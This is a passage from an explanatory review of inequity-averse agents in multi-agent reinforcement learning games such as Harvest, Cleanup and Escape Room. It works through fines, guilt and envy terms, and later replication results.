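The target doesn't need a social preference to respond to a fine, because the fine is part of the game's own reward. An apple is worth 1 point and a fine takes away 50, so eating an apple stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of a fine by more than 2 percentage points. Even unreliable policing could therefore deter selfish agents. This is a large advantage over guilt, which only changes the behaviour of agents that have it.

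Fines are also easier to learn from than the collapse of a patch, because a fine follows the meal within a few steps. Hughes and colleagues argue that fines discourage overconsumption "at precisely the correct time and place". They are right as long as the agent that is ahead is also the one overconsuming.

### The Harvest experiment

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Harvest and compared them with plain A3C learners. They measured the collective return, the number of apples eaten and sustainability, which is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. Sustainability is about 500 if agents eat at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode, and about 100 if they strip the map in the first 200 steps.

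When all five agents were averse to being ahead, the group did slightly better than the plain learners on all three measures. Aversion to being behind produced a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined agents that ate too much, and the harvest became sustainable.

The researchers then delayed the penalty for being behind, as they had done with guilt in Cleanup, and looked at how many apples the agents ate. They conclude that the penalty has to come at the same time as overconsumption for effective policing to emerge.

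A delay could disrupt the policing in at least two ways. An agent that receives the penalty late may never learn that firing the beam reduces it, and so may not fine anyone. Or it may fine at the wrong moments, so that its targets don't learn what to avoid. Counting the fines could help distinguish between these, which can't be done by counting only the apples eaten.

Removing the beam would be a more informative control. If aversion to being behind works only through fines, agents that have the aversion but no beam should do no better than plain learners. They might do worse, because they would still have a strong incentive to eat quickly. Hughes and colleagues don't report such a run.

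They do report that the method is very wasteful. Each hit removes 51 points from the group, so in Harvest

collective return = apples eaten − 51 × number of hits

and a fine benefits the group only if it leads to more than 51 extra apples. Comparing the two curves, Hughes and colleagues find that fines cost the group "huge amounts" of its resources, and they call this way of producing cooperation grossly inefficient. They don't say how many fines there were. The count of apples shows how well the resource survived, but it overstates how well the agents did.

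### When a threat to fine is credible

Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a credible fine, given in the last section, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that one player free rides, one enforcer considers fining it, and the other n − 2 players have contributed. Taking a point from the free rider costs the enforcer c. This narrows the gap between them by 1 − c, but also puts the enforcer c further behind each of the n − 2 bystanders. The fine is worthwhile if

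α · [(1 − c) − (n − 2)c]/(n − 1) > c

which simplifies to c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α)). Because of the bystanders, even unlimited envy has a limit. In a group of five, no enforcer acting alone would pay more than 0.25 to take away a point.

Fining is easier to justify with more enforcers, because an enforcer doesn't fall behind the others who pay. With five players, α = 5 and β = 0.05, the highest acceptable price rises from 0.21 with one enforcer to 0.26 with two.

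In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, enforcers take just enough from the free rider to draw level. The beam in Harvest takes 0.02 points from the enforcer for each point it takes from the target. At that rate, a single enforcer who is 10 points behind would take 10.2 points and lose 0.2, so the group would lose 10.4. But the beam has only one setting, and the group loses 51 points each time it hits. Much of the waste in Harvest may therefore come from the size of the fine the designers chose, though no reported experiment varies it.

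### The commons in theory and with human players

Fehr and Schmidt applied their utility function to a public good. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) applies it to a commons, using the payoffs from laboratory experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues. Eight players each decide how many units to take from a shared resource. A player who takes x units when the group takes X in total gains 18x − 0.25xX, so each unit is worth less as the group takes more.

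Without fines, selfish players take 8 units each, although the group would do best at 4.5 each. Aversion to being ahead can reduce how much they take. If everyone is taking x, one more unit gains a player about 18 − 2.25x and puts it about 18 − 2x ahead of each of the others. The player holds back if β times this lead is at least as large as the gain. The table applies this condition to eight players who all have β = 0.6, the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's estimates.

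| | Units per player | Units in total | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 4.5 | 36 | 324 |
| Lowest level that players with β = 0.6 can sustain | 6.9 | 55 | 235 |
| Selfish players | 8 | 64 | 128 |

Strong guilt in every player would thus recover a little over half of what selfishness wastes. Sustaining the best outcome would take a β of 0.875. (These figures follow from the published payoffs.)

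Such a group would be rare. Falk and colleagues show that a single selfish player rules out any equilibrium in which everyone takes the same amount and the total is below what a selfish group would take. Equilibria in which people take different amounts can still keep the total below that level with some selfish players, but only if more than half the group is averse to being ahead, and strongly so compared with their aversion to being behind. If a quarter of people are selfish, only about one in ten groups of eight people has no selfish member.

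Envy makes overuse worse when players can't fine each other. A player who is behind can narrow the gap by taking more, because this reduces the others' earnings by more than the player's own. If everyone is somewhat envious, there are equilibria in which the group takes even more than selfish players would. This supports the guess that aversion to being behind would lead to worse outcomes in Harvest if there were no beam.

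Ostrom's subjects behaved much as selfish players are predicted to. In the final round, the average totals in six sets of results were 60, 63, 63, 64, 70 and 78 units, compared with a predicted 64.

In theory, fines make restraint much more likely, because a few enforcers can keep a whole group of selfish players from taking as much as they otherwise would. Falk and colleagues find that enforcers will accept a higher price for fining if they are more envious, and also if they feel more guilt. An enforcer who lets the other enforcers pay for the fines ends up ahead of them, and guilt makes that unpleasant.

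Guilt also limits how much the enforcers themselves take. An agent averse only to being behind lacks this motive, so it can police the others without limiting its own take. If one agent in five is like this, the resource may still survive because the other four are taking less.

When Ostrom and colleagues let their subjects fine each other, the results were similar to those in Harvest. Subjects mostly fined those who had taken the most, and the group took somewhat less. But after subtracting the cost of the fines, groups did about as well as they had without them. Letting subjects talk worked better, with one opportunity raising the average net yield from 21% to 55% of the maximum and repeated opportunities raising it to 73%. Agents in Harvest have no way to make the kind of agreements that talking allows.

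### Whether fining the leader is cooperation

An agent that leaves sparse patches alone because it fears a fine is cooperating by the standard that Hughes and colleagues used to test whether Harvest was a social dilemma. The agent that imposes the fine is not necessarily cooperating, because it gains only from narrowing the gap between their rewards. In the small game described earlier, agents averse to being behind destroyed a richer neighbour's apples even though there was no commons to protect.

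The same motive can also protect the agent that did the damage. In the earlier example, A ate four apples from a dense patch, and B destroyed a sparse patch by eating its last apple. Agent C has α = 5 and β = 0, and neither C nor the two remaining agents have eaten anything lately. With the borrowed constants, A's trace is 3.4 and B's is 1. C's options are as follows.

| C's choice | C's gaps to those ahead | Penalty per step |
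|---|---|---|
| Fine nobody | 3.4 and 1 | 5.5 |
| Fine A | 2, 1 and 1 | 5.0 |
| Fine B | 4.4, 1 and 1 | 8.0 |

C gives up 1 point to fine A and avoids about 4.5 points of penalty over the life of the traces. Fining B only increases C's penalty. C therefore has a reason to fine A, which harvested sustainably, and not B, which harvested destructively.

A fine also protects its target from further fines, because the other agents have no envious reason to fine an agent whose trace is below theirs. An agent whose trace has dropped 40 points below the others' can eat an apple at every step for about 14 steps before it catches up, even if nobody else eats, and that is long enough to strip a small patch.

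If the target is also averse to being behind, it may start fining bystanders. In the worked example above, the former leader ends up 40 points behind three agents and 39 behind the one that fined it. At α = 5, its penalty is 199 per step. The former leader could reduce that penalty by 46 per step if it gave up 1 point to fine any of the three bystanders, which had done nothing to it. A single fine could therefore set off a series of others, each removing 51 points in total. These are calculations from the published reward, and no experiment has checked whether trained agents behave this way.

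Hughes and colleagues' theoretical argument for aversion to being behind assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. They give two reasons why this might happen. Policing agents may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation, and in Harvest, avoiding a policing agent may itself be cooperative. The second reason is plausible, since an agent that stays away from a policing agent leaves the apples there uneaten. But agents would leave those apples uneaten even if the policing agent fined everyone who came near, so a sustainable harvest isn't evidence that the fines fell mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues don't report how often the fined agents were overconsuming.

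If one agent drove the others off and kept the apples for itself, that would also be hard to call cooperation. Mohamed and colleagues found something similar in their commons game, where agents that could observe each other's true rewards produced the most, but almost all of the extra production went to one agent. Whom the fines target matters even more when some agents earn more per apple, as in the experiments by Demir and colleagues, because such an agent can be ahead while eating no more than the others.

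People's fines seem to follow conduct more closely. Falk and colleagues describe a public-goods experiment in which subjects gave up one point for every point they took away, so fining could not reduce the gap. An aversion to being behind predicts no fines in that case, yet 46.8% of the subjects who had cooperated fined defectors. They may have wanted to punish unkindness, and an agent with that motive would have less reason to fine A for standing in a good patch.

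Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built agents that punish harm instead of success. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It treats an action as defection if the network assigns that action an above-average probability, and it punishes worse defections more heavily.

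Foraging, one of the games Tang and colleagues used, resembles a commons. Twelve agents collect berries worth 3 points, but some agents can also take forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones to 1. The full method produced a collective reward of 439, compared with 61 without the network that identifies defection. This suggests the choice of target matters a great deal, although Tang and colleagues did not test Harvest or inequity-averse agents.

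### Whether fines deter and become rare

Even badly aimed fines might be worthwhile if agents needed only a few of them. Once everyone expects to be fined for overconsuming, nobody overconsumes, so no more fines are needed. The waste would then last only while the agents were learning.

In both Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium and the commons equilibrium, enforcers fine nobody as long as everyone cooperates. Under Fehr and Schmidt's estimates of people's preferences, 61.1% of random groups of four could sustain full contributions with the threat of fines, compared with 2.6% without it.

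Human subjects also respond to the threat of fines. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that subjects fined free riders at their own expense, and fined them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Fehr and Gächter attribute the large rise in cooperation to the credible threat. Fehr and Schmidt note that contributions were already higher in the first round with fines, when subjects had to decide before anyone could fine them. A learning agent like those in Harvest can't anticipate a fine in this way. Its behaviour changes only after it has received some fines, or at least lost reward by chance near a policing agent.

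Learning agents can nevertheless reach a state with few punishments. Tang and colleagues' agents punished often when others defected and rarely when others cooperated. They also punished less when earlier punishments had not reduced defection. Removing that adjustment left the collective reward in Foraging almost unchanged, at 438.8, but this total excludes the losses from punishment, which the adjustment is meant to reduce. The low rate of punishment under cooperation is also partly built into the method, which punishes only actions it classifies as defection.

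Aversion to being behind has no such rule. In the theory, fines stop because good behaviour leaves everyone with equal payoffs. In Harvest, payoffs keep becoming unequal even if every agent spares the sparse patches, since some agents will often be in a better place than others. With the borrowed constants, an agent that quickly collects four apples from a dense patch gets far enough ahead to make fining it worthwhile again. Unless the policing agent learns to ignore such leads, restraint by the others will reduce the number of fines but not end them.

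Hughes and colleagues don't show that fines become rare. They don't report the rate of fining over training, so it may have fallen from an even higher level, but they still describe the losses as huge. There is good evidence that fines preserve apples in Harvest, but no evidence that agents reach the less wasteful kind of deterrence, in which the threat alone is enough.

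## Why the games differ, and what later experiments found

In the 2018 experiments, aversion to being ahead helped mainly in Cleanup, and aversion to being behind helped only in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues explain this difference with a short model in their appendix. Their explanation depends on how many agents are already cooperating early in training. Later experiments support the result for public goods games like Cleanup but have not reproduced the result for commons games like Harvest.

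### The payoff argument

The earlier discussion of Cleanup covered the guilt half of the model. In the short term, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger payoff, d. If a share s of a large group cooperates, the average payoff is d − (d − c)s.

A defector is ahead of this average by (d − c)s. With a penalty of weight w on being ahead, the two payoffs become

cooperator: c

defector: d − w(d − c)s

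Cooperating then yields more reward once s exceeds 1/w. When w = 2, s must be more than half the group, and when w is 1 or less, cooperating never yields more.

Aversion to being behind works on cooperators, who are (d − c)(1 − s) below the average. They lose utility in proportion to this shortfall, with some weight e, and it gives them a reason to fine defectors. The model assumes that each defector's loss is proportional to the same shortfall, with a larger weight f:

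cooperator: c − e(d − c)(1 − s)

defector: d − f(d − c)(1 − s)

Now cooperating gives a higher payoff only when s is below 1 − 1/(f − e), so only when cooperators are few. The table shows both cases for c = 0, d = 1, w = 2, e = 1 and f = 3.

| Share cooperating | Guilt: cooperator | Guilt: defector | Fines: cooperator | Fines: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
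| 40% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 60% | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With guilt, a group that starts below 50% cooperation falls to none, and one that starts above 50% moves towards full cooperation. With fines, any group moves towards 50%, even if nobody cooperates at first. This is why early learning matters in Hughes and colleagues' account. Guilt can build on the first cooperators in Cleanup, but in Harvest, where agents first learn to defect, only fines can get cooperation started.

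The half about guilt is sound if the weight is large enough, but the half about fines has more serious problems.

One is the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors. In the formula, f has to exceed e by more than 1. Every fine that hits a cooperator narrows this difference, and if fines hit everyone equally, cooperating is never the better choice. In Harvest, the agent fined may simply be the one standing in the best patch.

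The model also makes fines heaviest when nobody cooperates, even though everyone then earns d, so nobody is behind or has a reason to fine. If each cooperator instead fines defectors in proportion to its own shortfall, and the defectors share the total, each defector loses an amount proportional to s, since more cooperators means more enforcers and fewer targets. With the numbers in the table, cooperating is then better than defecting only when more than half the group cooperates, the same pattern as with guilt. The original conclusion holds only if some of the enforcers are not cooperating. This is plausible in Harvest, where an agent can eat greedily and still fall behind because it is in a poor spot.

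These payoffs also don't explain why aversion to being behind failed in Cleanup. According to the table, fines should move a group to 50% cooperation from any starting point. Hughes and colleagues say that policing can't emerge if agents first learn to cooperate, but free riders soon appear in Cleanup too, and an agent averse to being behind has good reason to fine them. Their other explanation, that a fine doesn't teach an agent to clean, is more convincing.

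A direct test of the argument would start Harvest with agents that had already learned restraint. If early cooperation is what matters, guilt should then preserve that restraint. None of the later experiments described below tried this.

### Other explanations for the split

Both games had a fining beam and five agents, so neither fines nor group size alone can explain the split. But fines are better suited to Harvest, because it requires agents to refrain from something, while Cleanup requires them to do something. This difference may matter more than whether the game involves a commons or a public good, and the two distinctions may only happen to coincide here. A public good can also depend on restraint, as when the river stays clean as long as nobody dumps waste in it. If fines work by stopping harmful acts, aversion to being behind should help in that case too.

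Without fines, it should help in neither kind of game, because it only makes cooperating riskier, as in Hashidate's two-player version of the formula.

The weights are another possible cause. In the best 2018 settings, α was a hundred times as large as β, and Hughes and colleagues do not report how other values affected each game. Guilt may have done little in Harvest because it was weak. A stronger penalty would make an agent that is ahead leave apples uneaten. That restraint helps in Harvest, though the agent would spare dense patches as readily as sparse ones. In Cleanup, α = 5 creates an enormous incentive for an agent that is behind to eat, when it needs to learn to clean. A smaller α might have done less harm.

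Finally, the experiments used only one game for each class, Cleanup for public goods and Harvest for commons. The games also differ in whether agents can specialise, how soon damage appears, and whether any reward is available at the start. Any of these differences, rather than the distinction between public goods and commons, could have produced the different results.

### Inequity aversion in three games

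The most detailed later test is by Mohamed and colleagues (October 2026). They mainly asked whether agents can have social preferences without seeing one another's rewards, but for comparison they included the inequity-averse agent from 2018, which does see the others' rewards. They replaced A3C with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more recent learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

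The experiments used three games. Cleanup had five agents in the main experiments, and Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with the same fining beam, had seven. Escape Room is a small public-goods game with no fines. At each step, an agent can stay where it is, pull a lever and lose 1 point, or go to a door. If enough agents pull at the same step, the door opens and every agent standing at it gets 10 points. With five agents, three have to pull, so the group can earn at most 17 points, which is 20 for the two agents at the door minus 1 for each of the three that pull.

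Agents that could not see others' rewards estimated them. Each learned a model of its own reward, for example that eating an apple is worth a point, and applied it to what it saw the others do. Some also used a look-ahead, which added an estimate of each agent's future rewards to the record of its recent ones.

Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method on three training runs, then trained it in eight new runs with those settings fixed. The table shows the average collective return of some of these methods, including the purely benevolent agents described earlier, with 95% intervals for the two larger games.

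| Method | Escape Room | Cleanup | Poorest agent in Cleanup | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 | 248 ± 198 | 5 | 211 ± 2 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards (the 2018 method) | 17.0 | 964 ± 107 | 96 | −1,935 ± 4,576 |
| Inequity aversion, own estimates with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 | 271 ± 66 |
| Inequity aversion in the policy update, own estimates | 0.0 | 590 ± 188 | 40 | 212 ± 3 |
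| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 657 ± 86 |

The 2018 method therefore did well in both public-goods games and failed badly in the commons. In Escape Room and Cleanup, tuning gave little or no weight to aversion to being behind (α). It selected α = 0 and β = 1 in Escape Room with five agents, and α = 0 and β = 0.03 in Cleanup with both three and seven agents. For the seven Cleanup agents that relied on their own estimates, it selected α = 0.003 and β = 0.1. These weights agree with the 2018 finding, but they don't show how agents with only an aversion to being behind would have done.

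### Volunteering in Escape Room

The training reward explains why these weights suit Escape Room. Suppose that two agents are pulling the lever and a third is deciding whether to join them. If it doesn't, it is a point ahead of each of the two, which at β = 1 costs it

(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5

at that step, and at least as much again at every further step while they keep pulling. An episode can last five steps. If it pulls, it pays 1 point, the door opens and the episode ends. Guilt thus makes the third agent volunteer.

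Aversion to being behind would instead discourage agents from pulling the lever. Each agent at the lever ends up 11 points behind each of the two that leave, which subtracts another 5.5α from its reward. At α = 1, pulling would lower its reward by 6.5 points instead of 1, and without a beam the agent can't reduce the gap.

Guilt still doesn't give anyone a reason to pull first, because nobody is ahead until somebody has pulled. The agents have to find the lever by chance while exploring, just as the payoff argument requires some cooperators at the start. Guilt doesn't make the outcome fair either. Two agents left and got 10 points each, while the other three lost a point each, and the same three lost out in every episode. At β = 1, an agent that leaves has a guilt penalty of 33/4 = 8.25, which reduces its reward from 10 points to 1.75, so leaving is still worthwhile.

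### Why cleaners look poor

Cleanup shows a weakness in judging agents by their recent rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing lately, so it looks far behind one that has just eaten. An agent averse to being ahead can narrow this gap by eating less. This is why, during tuning, agents with true rewards stopped eating when the penalty was strong. Tuning then settled on a weak penalty.

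The look-ahead is meant to correct this by crediting the cleaner with the apples it can expect to eat later. It adds the value of the agent's current position, which is the agent's own prediction of future reward, to its recent rewards. This value is scaled so that an agent eating at a steady rate gets equal credit for the past and the future. When agents used their own estimates, adding the look-ahead doubled the collective return. Each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples, and the cleaning was also fairly evenly spread, with the two poorest agents doing 51% of it (an equal split would be 40%). Under most of the other methods, the group split into eaters and cleaners. The benevolent agents produced more apples in total, but their poorest agent earned nothing because it spent its time cleaning.

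The reason the look-ahead works is less clear. Under the published formula, an agent adds a future value to its own total and to everyone else's. If cleaning benefits everyone equally, these additions cancel and the gap stays the same. The gap narrows only if the agent values the cleaner's position more highly than the eater's. Mohamed and colleagues say they have not tested their explanations directly.

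The ranking of the methods also depends on group size. With three agents, the 2018 method produced 820 apples and own estimates with look-ahead produced 664, although results for the latter varied widely between runs. With seven agents, the 2018 method produced 345, while own estimates produced 1,006 with the look-ahead and 1,069 without it. The look-ahead therefore can't explain the advantage in the larger group. The estimates are also close to the true rewards, so the cause may be the larger penalty that tuning happened to select (0.1 instead of 0.03). Mohamed and colleagues suggest instead that true rewards make each comparison too sharp, but they did not isolate either cause.

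### The collapse in Commons Harvest

Agents can reach a collective return of −1,935 only by fining each other heavily. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the inequity-averse agents "almost stop harvesting or fire at one another".

The interval suggests that most runs ended near zero. If seven runs had ended at zero and one at −15,480, the mean would be −1,935 and the 95% interval would be ± 4,576, as published. Other combinations are possible, but one disastrous run would also fit the interval for the poorest agent. In the disastrous run, agents would have hit each other about 300 times per episode, which looks like the chain reaction of fines described in the last section. In the other runs, the agents would have eaten almost nothing and done worse than selfish ones.

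Envy can't be the whole explanation for the firing. With one of their two tuned settings, benevolent agents that used their own estimates also ended with an average of −1,604. With nine agents, almost every method that included a social preference collapsed. The beam takes 50 points and an apple is worth only 1, so the beam is dangerous whatever the agents' preferences are.

The inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates avoided the collapse. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the weaker penalty for being behind, which tuning had selected. These agents collected 271 points, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but agents in a control that only rescaled their own rewards collected 302. The improvement over selfish agents therefore isn't evidence that inequity aversion taught restraint. Benevolent agents collected 657 points, although one agent got most of the apples.

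This experiment did not reproduce the 2018 result in Harvest, but it does not clearly refute it either, because the learning algorithm, the map and the group size all differed. It also gave every agent both aversions, whereas the 2018 result came from groups with only an aversion to being behind, and even from a single such agent.

### What happens when agents see less

In the main experiments, each agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that saw only the 15 by 15 cells around them, as in the 2018 games. Inequity aversion with own estimates and look-ahead had been the fairest method in Cleanup with a full view. With the limited view, agents using this method earned nothing without memory and about 400 points with it.

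The look-ahead was at fault, not the estimates, whose correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 or higher. To value another agent's position, an agent has to judge a small window of the map that it may never have seen from that position. It gets the value wrong and reacts to a gap that doesn't exist. Two controls support this explanation. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from 0 to 111. Adding it to agents that saw the true rewards lowered their return to zero, compared with 573 for the 2018 method at its own tuned setting.

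The look-ahead therefore helps only if agents can judge one another's prospects. The 2018 method is cruder, but it did better with a small window because a record of recent rewards doesn't depend on what an agent can see.

### Why the penalty belongs in the reward

Researchers can add a social preference to the reward, as in 2018, or to the score that the training algorithm gives each action for how much better it turned out than expected.

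When inequity aversion enters through the score, an agent that is ahead gives less weight to its own score and more to the scores of those behind it. With β = 1, an agent ahead of all the others ignores its own score and learns from the average of theirs. But being ahead doesn't reduce its reward, and the size of its lead makes no difference, so it has no incentive to give up that lead. When the penalty is part of the reward, a larger lead reduces the reward more, and the agent can learn to avoid large leads.

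The difference between putting inequity aversion in the score and putting it in the reward is clearest in Escape Room. In the score, it earned nothing at any group size, while in the reward, with own estimates, it reached the optimum with anywhere from three to twelve agents. The difference was smaller in Cleanup, where the score version with three agents earned 689 points, against 373 for plain PPO, and shared them almost equally. Benevolence, by contrast, works well in the score because it doesn't depend on a comparison and gives an action credit whenever the others do well. Each version was tuned separately, so these results compare the best version of each method and do not isolate the effect of placement.

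### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei and colleagues, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared inequity aversion with a reward that combines concern for others and concern for equality. The paper appeared in July 2026, though it carries the heading of a 2022 conference. With two agents, the combined utility is

u = (a · R₁^ρ + (1 − a) · R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

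where R₁ is the agent's own future return, R₂ is the other agent's, and a is the weight on its own. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ give more importance to whichever agent has less.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents whose cleaning beam failed half the time. Agents trained with their combined reward earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined reward, but in only two of ten with inequity aversion. The inequity-averse agents narrowed the gap between their rewards mainly by leaving apples for their partner, not by cleaning more. This goes against the 2018 claim that cleaning is the quickest way to relieve guilt, although each agent here had only one other agent to share the apples with.

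In Harvest, again with two agents, inequity-averse agents earned 0.43 points per step, selfish agents earned 0.49, and agents with the combined reward earned 0.72. These figures come from a single random seed, so the small difference between inequity aversion and selfishness may be chance. Still, neither this result nor the collapse in Commons Harvest supports the 2018 result.

Wei and colleagues varied altruism and fairness separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led agents to clean more, while more fairness led them to divide the cleaning more evenly without changing the total. In Harvest, fairness had little effect except at an extreme setting. They did not vary aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind separately.

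The formula nevertheless treats being ahead and being behind very differently. At the settings used in Cleanup (a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2), an agent values an equal split of ten points at 5, having 8 to the other's 2 at only 3.2, and having 2 to the other's 8 at 5.5. So the most successful agents disliked being ahead and slightly preferred being behind to being equal. This fits the idea that aversion to being behind hinders the supply of a public good, but these agents also give more weight to their partner's return than to their own, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

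### Guilt about outcomes instead of leads

Guilt can be modeled without comparing earnings. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, trained two agents that took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery, with separate draws for the chooser and the partner. If the chooser picked the lottery and the partner got less than the lottery's expected value, the chooser received a penalty proportional to the shortfall.

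In a lottery that pays 20 or 0, with an expected value of 10, a chooser whose partner gets 0 receives the same penalty whether it wins 20 or 0 itself. When both get 0 they are equal, so an agent averse to being ahead would receive no penalty. The penalty is for having caused a bad outcome, and there is no term for being behind. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about why the two aversions have different effects.

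Mehta and Shah's experiment shows how hard it is to base a guilt weight on human data. They estimated the weight from the happiness ratings of 40 people, comparing how they felt about a partner's loss when they had made the choice themselves and when the partner had made it. The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all. Agents with this weight chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the 48% for people. Agents with a weight of 1 chose it 40% of the time, and agents without guilt 10%. Each agent figure comes from one training run, so the difference between 40% and 46% may be noise. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risk, whereas these agents needed a guilt penalty to choose it often.

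### Whether anyone has separated the two aversions

Other papers use inequity-averse agents mainly as a baseline for a new method, and most of them keep the weights from 2018. *Role Play* (2024) uses α = 5 and β = 0.05 together in both Cleanup and Harvest, so its results can't separate the effects of the two aversions. In Cleanup, it also replaces these agents' fining action with standing still, because otherwise they became unresponsive after training. It describes the β term as a reward for being ahead. If the code does the same, the term would encourage agents to get ahead instead of discouraging them.

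*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) uses aversion to being ahead alone, with α = 0 and β = 0.05, but only in Cleanup and without a matching group averse only to being behind. Its fading constant λ is 0.95. If γ is 0.99, the penalty to a leading agent for each apple it eats adds up to as much as 0.84 points over time, almost twice the 0.46 calculated earlier for the same β. Experiments with the same β may therefore test different strengths of guilt.

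*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that rewards alone don't show who did the work. Its agents therefore multiply each other's recent rewards by an estimate of how much each agent changed its surroundings, and compare the results. They earned 54% more than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and 39% more in Harvest. But the method changes the penalties for being ahead and being behind at the same time. Its impact estimate also doesn't distinguish help from harm, so stripping a patch of apples counts as a large impact.

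The 2018 experiments therefore seem to be the only ones that tested each aversion alone in both games. A proper replication would give agents only one aversion, try several weights in each game, and run Harvest both with and without the beam. It would also have to report γ and λ.

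## Agents that are permanently ahead

In the experiments described so far, all agents in a game had the same abilities and earned the same reward for each apple. An agent that was ahead had either left the work to others or been lucky with its patch. An agent can also be ahead because it has a lasting advantage, meaning that it earns more for the same work or has greater power, such as a stronger beam, whatever the other agents do.

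The inequity penalties depend only on rewards, so an agent with a given lead incurs the same penalty whether the lead comes from free riding or from a lasting advantage. If every agent started to cooperate in the same way, a free rider would lose its lead, because the lead came from not contributing, but an agent with a lasting advantage would stay ahead.

### A richer side in the button games

The three button games described earlier, which Hughes and colleagues call Dictate, Give and Take, are the simplest experiments with an unearned lead. The left agent is richer only because of where it starts. In Dictate, guilt led it to send away its own apples, and in Give, guilt led it to add apples to the other room. In Take, envy led the right agent to destroy the left agent's apples.

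In Give and Take, an agent loses nothing by pressing the button, so any positive weight on the relevant penalty is a reason to press. An agent that presses at the start of Take destroys two thirds of the apples in the game. It could become equal by destroying fewer, but an agent averse only to being behind has no reason to limit how many it destroys.

Dictate is a harder test, because the left agent loses a point for each apple it sends and closes the gap by only 2. Under the published formula, sending apples is worthwhile only if the cumulative weight β/(1 − γλ) is above 0.5. The weight is 0.46 with β = 0.05 and the constants taken from Demir and colleagues. Since the agents did send apples, Hughes and colleagues probably used reward traces that fade more slowly (γλ above about 0.9) or a larger β in this game.

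Guilt can therefore lead an agent to give up part of an unearned advantage. But pressing the button in Dictate reduced the agent's earnings from the game, and the designers had fixed β, so the experiment can't show whether the aversion would persist if training could change β.

### Equal work for unequal pay

Agents in Harvest cannot give each other apples. Demir and colleagues built a version of the game in which five agents receive 1.5 points per apple and the other five receive 0.5. If all ten leave the sparse patches alone and eat the same number of apples at a steady rate, they are all cooperating, but the five with the higher reward are always ahead.

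Each time every agent eats an apple, the gap between an agent with higher rewards and one with lower rewards grows by 1 point, which adds up to about 9.2 points as the trace decays. Each agent compares itself with nine others, five of them from the other group. The table uses the weights that Demir and colleagues chose for Harvest, α = 3 and β = 0.05.

| Agent | Reward per apple | Penalty per apple | Net |
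|---|---|---|---|
| Better paid | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Poorer | 0.5 | 15.3 | −14.8 |

Both kinds of agent lose reward, although neither has done anything wrong. The poorer agents could close the gap by eating three times as many apples as the others or by stopping the others from eating. In this version, a beam hit removes the target for 25 steps, after which only about 6% of the target's trace is left. A poorer agent therefore has a strong reason to fire at a better-rewarded one that is harvesting sustainably.

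### Unequal versions of Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues made four unequal games, two with unequal pay and two with unequal power.

| Game | Agents | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, pay | 1 and 1 | One earns 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Losing a coin to the other costs the better-paid agent 3 points and the poorer one 1. |
| Coins, power | 1 and 1 | When the stronger agent takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. |
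| Harvest, pay | 5 and 5 | Half earn 1.5 per apple and half earn 0.5. |
| Harvest, power | 5 and 5 | Half have a wider beam. |

They confirmed that all four were still social dilemmas, then trained agents with deep Q-learning. Each agent learns to predict the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest predicted value. They ran every method ten times.

In Harvest with unequal pay, learners without inequity aversion stripped the map of apples, and the poorer ones fired more often. With inequity aversion, the poorer agents stopped moving and the better-paid agents took the remaining apples. The better-paid agents scored high on sustainability, but this is poor evidence of restraint because half the group had stopped moving.

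Demir and colleagues attribute the poorer agents' standing still to the heavy penalty they receive. The size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because standing still does nothing to reduce it. By the formula, a poorer agent that eats an apple gains half a point and avoids about 7.6 points of penalty, as long as it stays behind. More likely, the agents failed to learn that eating helps them. The penalty depends mostly on what five other agents are eating, so an agent may have trouble detecting the effect of its own meal.

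The same weights worked better than plain learning when all ten agents had equal pay, so the failure came from combining these weights with unequal pay. (This also gives inequity aversion some support in a commons game, though the agents had both aversions and a beam that removes its target instead of fining it.)

In Harvest with unequal beams, inequity aversion raised returns and sustainability and reduced the time agents spent removed from the game. But it widened the gap on these measures between agents with wide beams and those with normal beams.

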